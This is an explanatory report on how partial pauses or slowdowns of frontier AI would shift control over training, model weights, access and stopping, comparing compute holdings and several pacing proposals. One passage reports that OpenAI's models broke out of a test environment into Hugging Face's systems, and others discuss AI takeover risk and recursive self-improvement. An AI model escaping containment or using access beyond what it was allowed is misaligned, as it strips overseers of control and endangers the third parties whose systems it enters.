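# Who controls frontier AI under a partial pause or slowdown

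## What a slowdown would restrict and who controls frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work that produces them. A few American companies lead that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. A slowdown that applies to only some developers changes who holds the strongest systems as well as how fast those systems improve.

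### What goes into a frontier system, and what a rule could limit

A frontier model requires compute (the chips and computing capacity that train and run it), algorithms, data, and researchers who find the algorithms and choose the data. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the developer uses many thousands of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training on tasks follows, much of it in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are practice settings where a program scores the model's attempts. The finished model is essentially a file of weights. The developer also needs chips to run the model for users and to carry out the many smaller experiments researchers use to design the next large training run.

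The simplest thing to restrict is the large training run. Anthropic restricted its own in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei conceded that this research would make up part of the lost time, though far from all of it. A limit on large runs alone therefore lets better methods accumulate, to the benefit of whoever trains first when the limit ends.

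A cap on total compute would cover the experiments too, but it would also restrict other work done on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably accounted for under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest likely went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and uses such as Instagram's recommender systems. A cap would also slow progress less than its size suggests, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about American laboratories. OpenAI's compute, for example, has grown about fourfold a year, so losing half of it would undo six months of growth.

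Limits on research are harder to define. A government could forbid particular lines of work, or pause all AI research and development while it negotiates with other countries, as Lifland (2026) recommends in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It could also restrict the use of AI systems as researchers. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a markedly stronger model to improve its successors, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article.

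That last restriction is prominent because of recursive self-improvement. Nolan explains the term as AI doing a substantial share of the work of designing and training its successors, so that each model might produce the next faster than human researchers could. Progress would then compound and depend less and less on the number and speed of human researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, and gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. Writing code is only part of research, and the figure does not measure how much faster the work has become. But if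 progress does compound, a developer that may use its best model for research for a month while its rival may not would gain much more than a month of ordinary progress, so the choice of whom to exempt would matter more.

Finally, a rule could delay the release of new models. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. But a delay does affect control, because only the developer, and anyone the developer or a government lets in, can use the newest model while everyone else works with an older one.

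### Who can train, hold, admit and stop

In practice, control over frontier AI consists of the powers to train a model, hold its weights, grant access to it, and order a stop. Google comes closest to having all four, since it designs its own chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and runs DeepMind. Most other developers depend on other organizations for some of these powers.

Training AI models requires chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, and part of a second from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the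 world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The hyperscalers in turn depend on chip suppliers, and Nvidia chips provide most of the compute at each of them except Google.

Governments influence who controls frontier AI through the chip trade. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips can be sold to China. After Washington tightened the rules on one of them, the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance. These controls affect future shipments but do little about chips already in data centres. Epoch AI's breakdown is by company, groups Chinese buyers together, and has no figure for armed forces or government agencies. The missing figures matter if the exemption under discussion is a military one.

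Developers normally keep a model's weights to themselves, along with the ability to copy, alter or delete the model, but their control is incomplete. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers through its Azure cloud, and OpenAI receives a share of the revenue but has no operational control of those chips. Epoch AI guesses that this adds about 25 per cent, and at most 50 per cent, to the compute behind OpenAI's models. Weights can also be stolen, and better security for them was one of the two main reasons Amodei gave for Anthropic's delay. Some developers publish the weights of their models, known as open-weight models, so that others can run and modify them on their own machines.

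Customers usually use a closed model through an account with the developer or a cloud company, which can filter what they do and close the account. The US government has also begun to restrict access. In mid-2026 its export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, by Nolan's account. Some people who are refused access still get it, however. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" in China that resell access to Claude through intermediaries abroad.

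The power to order a stop is the most widely dispersed of all. A company can halt its own work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted one of them, a research prototype, and blocked its own researchers from accessing it. A cloud company could presumably switch off a customer's machines, regardless of the contract terms. The American interventions that summer affected who could use a finished model but, judging by Nolan's account, did not affect training. No company can order a rival to stop, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of agreement among rivals to slow down together are legally difficult and need government support. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

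### The present distribution

Epoch AI estimated how much compute the main developers had at the end of 2025, but warned that these figures are more tentative than its usual data. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. Around 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to service. The Chinese row is based on chips sold, about 20 million in all, and on Epoch's ownership data.

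| Developer | AI compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | rented |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 600,000 to 700,000 | mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4 million or so | Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of the 2.3 million Meta owned | mostly Meta's |
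| All Chinese companies together | about 1 million (just over 5 per cent of the world total) | their own |

Chinese companies together owned about as much AI compute as Anthropic alone was renting. This somewhat understates China's compute, because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The leading American labs still have roughly 16 times the compute of Chinese labs when foreign rentals are included, according to a figure from the think tank IFP cited by ChinaTalk.

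OpenAI's share of the world's computing power rose in 2025, when its own stock grew about fourfold and the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with a combined share of 20 per cent kept growing that much faster than the world total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold around 80 per cent within five. It calls this illustration naive and doubts that, without an economic transformation, such growth can continue once the spare capacity is used up. Even so, compute may well become concentrated in fewer hands without a slowdown, so a fair judgement of any slowdown has to compare it with that prospect rather than with today's shares.

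The gaps in capability are much narrower than the gaps in chips. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). ChinaTalk starts from an average gap of about seven months, which Epoch measured by public release dates, and adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. China stays this close partly by drawing on the United States, through smuggled chips, training on the outputs of American models, purchased RL environments and espionage. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate these sources from China's own compute, talent and data,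 and conclude that today's gap is a poor guide to the gap under a slowdown.

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a new capability stays under anybody's control. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In a typical case from the underlying Epoch AI data, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the lag had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

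Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, gives no later overall figure, but it includes two narrower estimates from the autumn that show a longer lag. Open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months behind in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Government testers found similar lags. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, 4 to 7 months behind in cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, rated the same model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Four to seven months seems a fair range for the second half of 2026, but whether the gap is widening or narrowing depends on whose tests one uses.

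Open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but distinct groups. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights, while OpenAI and Google have published weights for some of their models. A rule for closed models and a rule for American companies would therefore leave different developers unrestricted.

### Pauses, partial slowdowns and the question they raise

A pause halts specified frontier development for a time or until some condition holds. Anthropic's six-week delay was a small pause, covering one company and one stage of the work. A slowdown, or pacing, reduces the speed of development without halting it, such as through a waiting period before new models may assist in research. Amodei (2026) keeps to this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asks for a slower pace.

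A partial slowdown restricts some frontier developers but not others. The standard example is a slowdown under American law while Chinese companies continue. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if the democracies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. An exemption is freedom from the restriction, either granted by the rule or resulting from a threshold, a missing signature or weak enforcement. For instance, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A proxy is a company, laboratory or other state that does restricted work on behalf of a government. For example, a government that had signed a limit on training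 could pay a laboratory in a non-signing country to train a model and hand over the weights.

Axios describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. This explains their reluctance to go first, but even a slowdown that binds everyone has winners. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argued in September 2026 that a slowdown confined to American laboratories would handicap them, whereas one that also bound China would freeze the race while the American lead still existed. A universal slowdown therefore tends to preserve whatever ranking exists when it starts, while having no slowdown may favour the companies that are adding compute fastest. A partial slowdown, which binds only some developers, has to be compared with both cases to see who would gain power to train models, hold the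 weights, grant access and order a stop.

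## The main proposals and whom each would bind

Proposals for slowing frontier AI range from a promise by one company to a treaty for every country. Their effect on control depends on what they limit, whom they bind, who may change or lift the limit, what ends it, and whether it applies to government and military projects. Most of the proposals cover companies in detail but governments' own work only briefly.

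### A halt for everyone

The best-known early call for a pause was "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It did not mention government or military projects. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched xAI a few months later, but no leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not yet deceive people much or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from a pause.

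Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) published a much more detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

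The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers could not repeat either run. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research towards superintelligence, because better methods would otherwise get more capability out of the same computation.

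The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would apply to university departments and small firms as well as OpenAI.

Scher and colleagues want every country to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their coalition would therefore start with the United States and China, add as many other countries as possible, and put pressure on those that stay out. The pressure would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, move on to sanctions, and could end with action to disrupt a holdout's project. In principle, a country that refused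 to sign would not be exempt. Whether the coalition could enforce this is much less certain, and Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict.

The ban appears to cover government work, so a state laboratory that trained above the ceiling would be breaking the treaty. The limits apply to training runs and chips regardless of who owns them, and Scher and colleagues name a covert state-backed project inside a member country as one of the threats.

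An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, but Scher and colleagues keep the number small so that the council can change the rules quickly. It would need to do so because the computation required for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If any of that progress continued, a fixed ceiling on computation would permit increasingly capable models. Two governments would therefore decide, for everyone, how capable a new model may be. A country such as France or India would be under the same ceiling with much less say over it.

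The restrictions have no end date. Conditions for lifting them may include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The monitored project is important for control because it suggests that the halt could end with one international developer instead of several competing companies.

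Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead and that governments could abuse the machinery for tracking chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison only works if those people could control the system, which Scher and colleagues elsewhere think unlikely. Governments do not yet want such a treaty, so the plan is to reach it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Some developers would presumably be free to continue until the later stages, so even this plan for a universal halt might pass through a period of partial slowdown.

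### Plan A: slow progress and open research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a scenario. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Development continues, but more slowly. Much of the progress comes from a growing stock of chips, while their agreement holds back improvements in algorithms.

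Plan A does this in an unusual way, by requiring all AI research to be public. The AI Futures Project gives its reasons in *How to pace the US frontier*, a later article about domestic rules. Open research is easier to verify, lets more people join the discussion of safety, and gives a company less reason to look for new capabilities, since its rivals would get the results for free. It also lets trailing companies and countries catch up, which spreads control over frontier AI more widely. But open research shares only methods, and a country with few chips still could not train a frontier model, so access to chips would matter more in deciding who leads.

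Chips create another problem for a long slowdown. If companies keep buying them but may not use them to advance the frontier, they build up a large reserve, which the AI Futures Project compares to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed, whoever had the largest reserve could use it for training and advance very quickly. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's large computing sites stay vulnerable to attack by the other. As in nuclear deterrence, neither government gains much from a sprint if the other can destroy the data centres it needs. But only governments able to carry out such an attack would have this power, which excludes smaller countries and the companies whose data centres would be the targets.

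Plan A also has to deal with government projects. The AI Futures Project wants verification that would work against a state, which is far more able than a company to tamper with equipment or interfere with the supply chain. It also worries about "dark compute", chips that no outsider is monitoring.

Readers of the announcement disagreed mostly about the openness. One argued that publishing everything might give everyone an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and post Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, both could hide more computing power than outsiders could, and each could run the system without the other finding out. One of Plan A's authors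 added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

The risk of publishing algorithmic research depends on how much algorithmic progress requires large numbers of chips. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that about 90 per cent of it does, though he gave no evidence for the figure. If he is roughly right, openness carries little risk, because few people could use what they read. If a small group could find an efficient algorithm, publication is dangerous, and secrecy puts the discovery in the hands of two governments. Plan A includes a longer and stricter halt, "Plan S", as an option in its scenario and says that it might even be better. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, uses the name Plan S for the draft treaty of 2025.

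### Rules for American companies

In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. After the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026, the AI Futures Project spent most of a week working out how the United States could begin by itself. Its four options would all apply to frontier companies under American law. Its default plan starts with the simplest option and moves towards those that would work better but are harder to run.

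The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company keeps for internal use. The government could impose it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Companies would still have revenue but no compute left for training. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The pause would not stop all progress, because companies could stockpile AI-generated training data for later and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

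A looser version would require companies to use at least, say, 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that slipped capabilities work into that share would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do the forbidden work and send back the results.

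Dividing each company's compute by percentage keeps the American companies in the same order. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1 million. Five per cent of each is 85,000 and 50,000, so OpenAI would still have 1.7 times as much. This does nothing to preserve the order between countries, because Chinese companies, which together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at that time, could use as many of them for research as they liked.

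The government could restrict which models may help with AI research, rather than divide compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get to use a new model before the developer's researchers could use it to build the next one, the reverse of what often happens now. The faster AI research becomes automated, the more the rule would constrain developers, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will have much effect have less reason to object.

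In theory, the AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. To illustrate how such a limit might be derived, the group supposes that a full-speed transition from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take a year and a half and carry a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover. Good regulation might reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Divided among three companies over the period, 40 per cent is roughly 1 per cent a month each. These figures are illustrative guesses, and the group calls the threshold enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

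A risk ceiling would reward a company for using safer methods, which a fixed share of compute does not. It would also give a lot of power to the assessors and whoever chooses them. A government that disliked a company could pressure the assessors to find it too risky, and their bias would be hard to prove. The AI Futures Project raises this objection itself. Percentages of compute are cruder, but they are the same for everyone and an auditor can check them.

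None of the four options mentions government or military AI projects. Read literally, they would leave a government laboratory free to train its own model or to use the newest systems for research. The armed forces would presumably count as an outside customer, so a company that sold most of its compute to the Pentagon could meet the 70 per cent minimum. The group may not have intended either result, but a legislator who copied the proposal would have to decide whether to allow each one.

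Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the federal government would set the limits and auditors inside the companies would check compliance. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030, though some members would start pacing now. The slowdown would have no fixed end date. The United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead, so the group thinks slowing at home would gain a year or so at most.

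Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are less sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes preparing for pacing without yet doing it. The government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's work crossed one, incentives would push it to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI more quickly. The proposal would bind no company until its work crossed a threshold, and would then bind only part of what it does.

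They hold every policy to five criteria:

- It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
- It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries.
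- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

The last two criteria are about control, and they are a useful test for the other proposals. A cautious company that slows down alone loses ground to other companies, and the United States would lose ground to other countries if it slowed alone. A rule that covers every American company solves only the first problem, which may be why Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China. The criterion about misuse is harder to satisfy. A risk ceiling that depends on the judgement of a few assessors seems weak on it, and so does a council of two governments.

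Many of the 23 recommendations are for more transparency, and Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure over disclosure to officials alone. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require both. Developers would have to publish how they review a new model's risks before using it internally. They would also have to send confidential reports on those risks to the Department of Commerce and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

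### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September 2026 essay has the widest scope of the proposals, extending from a single company to the whole world. In the first of its three steps, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, the democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can. The steps can overlap, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

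Amodei wants embedded evaluators so that outsiders can confirm that a company is keeping its promises. Without that check, a rival has little reason to rely on a promise to slow down. The evaluators do not slow development by themselves, and the limits come with the agreement among democracies. He gives no end date for the limits, and describes pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models. But he thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

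In September it was unclear who would set the pace of AI development. Amodei wanted laws, but thought companies should work out standards together in the meantime because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The criticism has some force whether or not Amodei is sincere, because a common pace would tend to keep the companies in their present order, which benefits the leader.

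By November Amodei had given government a much larger part. His second essay outlines a federal law with five principles. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them, companies would have to

1. assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
2. submit to independent testing, with government authority to block models it considers unsafe;
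3. admit embedded evaluators;
4. wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help develop more advanced ones;
5. meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, the government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, provided that officials followed a defined administrative process. This would go beyond the American interventions of summer 2026 and let the government order a stop, a power that now belongs mainly to each company. The duties fall on companies, and Common Dreams' summary mentions no equivalent for the government's own projects.

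The waiting period resembles the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule but is much shorter, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have some time to study each new model before it helped build its successor, which would keep the cycle of improvement under their control. The federal law would mostly set a minimum standard. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. A developer could therefore face a stricter limit in one state than in another.

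Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. According to Freedom Bunker, its researchers must now wait 14 days before they use a new frontier model to help develop later ones, unless the work is on safety. It will extend the six-week delay to pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at spotting misuse. All of this depends on Anthropic's own judgement. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one that Amodei wants Congress to impose, presumably because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

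A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. A permanent ban would require no decision about when to restart, but a US ban would leave other countries free to build superintelligent AI.

### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei would also try to slow the developers outside his plan. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies must keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because the lead gives them room to slow down. He would end sales of AI chips to China and penalise Chinese companies for distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Indian Express reports that he also wants limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against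 model theft. In the November essay he backs three bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

An example with invented numbers shows why he pairs the two policies. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half its normal pace, while China continues at full speed. China then gains six months each year, and the lead is gone after two years. China would still be exempt from the slowdown under the paired policies, but if the controls cut it to three-quarters of its pace, it would gain only three months each year and the lead would last four years.

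Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would together apply export controls to countries that stay outside it. Amodei would apply them to China itself. In November he restated his third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It is not obvious why Beijing would accept a slowdown on those terms, since it would be agreeing to stay behind with fewer chips. Fist and colleagues, however, expect a larger American lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Amodei thought governments were unlikely to agree on a global pause, according to TechRadar, and did not expect it to be easy to give a global standards body real power.

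How far the United States can rely on its lead over China depends on how long safety work takes. Amodei hopes to do a great deal of it in a year or two, and export controls might extend the lead enough to allow that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He recommends his pause in AI research partly to show China that the United States seriously wants an international deal. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to Amodei's main plan. Nobody yet knows how long alignment will take, so choosing between the two plans is largely a guess.

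### The proposals by scope

The table sorts the proposals by how many developers each is meant to bind, though a proposal may never reach that many. Amodei appears several times because the steps he proposes differ in scope.

| Scope | Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What ends it | Government and military projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Anthropic's own measures, as Freedom Bunker reports them | Use of new models in research for 14 days; start of the next pretraining run | Anthropic | The 14 days; Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security work | Outside its reach |
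| One country | Four options from the AI Futures Project | Compute for capabilities, age of the models used in research, or level of risk | US government, with outside auditors | No fixed date; the US could speed up if China caught up | Not mentioned |
| One country | Pacing design by Fist and colleagues | The riskiest automated AI research, once it passes a threshold | US government sets thresholds and incentives | Applies only above a threshold | Incentives apply to companies |
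| One country | Five principles from Amodei | Training, internal use and release of risky models; use of new models in research | Congress, then testers and a qualified agency | A wait of 60 to 90 days for each model, which the agency can extend; safety thresholds | Duties fall on companies |
| Coalition of democracies | Second step of the September plan by Amodei | Rate of "unchecked" progress | Companies, with government support | No date given | Framed as coordination among companies |
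| Coalition led by the US and China | Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Speed of progress, especially in algorithms; secrecy of research | The two governments | Superintelligence in 2040, in the scenario | Verification has to work against states |
| All capable states | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence; unmonitored chips | Executive Council, at first the US and China | Conditions on safety and control, possibly after decades | Appear to fall under the limits |
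| All capable states | Third step of the September plan by Amodei | Left to negotiation | Governments | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation |
| All capable developers | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they failed to act | At least six months | Not mentioned |

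## How exemptions arise and who gains from them

Many of the exemptions in these proposals, such as those for governments' own projects, look like drafting oversights. Governments and companies can also seek exemptions, and a state whose consent is needed for a treaty is well placed to get one.

### Five routes to an exemption

A developer can continue its work under a partial pause in five ways. The rule may explicitly exempt it, its work may fall below a threshold, its government may refuse to sign, officials may not enforce the rule against it, or someone the rule doesn't cover may do the work for it.

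Article 2(3) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The Act does not impose a slowdown, but a legislator drafting a pause could easily copy the exemption. An American pause with the same wording would let a company keep training a model as long as the Pentagon was the model's only user.

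The AI Act also has a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A developer that reached similar capability with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would avoid the presumption, though the European Commission could still designate its model. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Developers can let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, so being covered has little effect yet. If a binding pause used a classified threshold, the public could not tell who was exempt or why.

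The simplest way for a country to exempt itself from a slowdown treaty is to refuse to sign it. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). No slowdown treaty exists, but if other countries concluded one without the United States, it would not bind the companies that lead the field.

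The US government's suspension of Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 may have been selective enforcement. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody, and that the company said people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. If so, officials stopped one company's product and left comparable ones running. This does not prove favouritism, because Anthropic had an interest in making the comparison and officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer.

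Finally, a government that has signed a limit could use a proxy, paying a foreign laboratory to train for it and then claiming that it had trained nothing. This remains hypothetical. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips those centres use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting abroad is only a partial example of using a proxy, because a company can do it without any government asking.

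Carve-outs, thresholds and missing signatures are normally visible before an agreement is reached, so negotiators can argue about them. Selective enforcement and the use of proxies mostly appear afterwards, and whoever benefits has a reason to hide them.

### The bargain

Suppose a rule takes effect only if a leading state and a trailing state both accept it. If either refuses, both keep racing. Each state cares about how much safer the rule makes AI, which benefits both equally, and about its standing relative to the other, where one state's gain is the other's loss. The numbers below are invented, and continued racing counts as zero for both states.

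| Rule on offer | Safety gain for each | Change in standing (leader / follower) | Leader's total | Follower's total | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Binds both | 6 | +1 / −1 | 7 | 5 | Nobody |
| Exempts the leader | 3 | +6 / −6 | 9 | −3 | The follower |
| Exempts the leader, which compensates the follower | 3 | +6 / −6 | 8 | 1 | Nobody |
| Exempts the follower | 3 | −6 / +6 | −3 | 9 | The leader |

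The leader would most like an exemption for itself, but the follower would then be worse off than in a race and would refuse. So the leader offers compensation, such as access to its finished models, that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the follower's by 4. The follower now signs, because it gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get in a race. The leader gets 8, which is more than the 7 it would get under a rule that binds both states. But together they get 9, compared with 12 under that rule.

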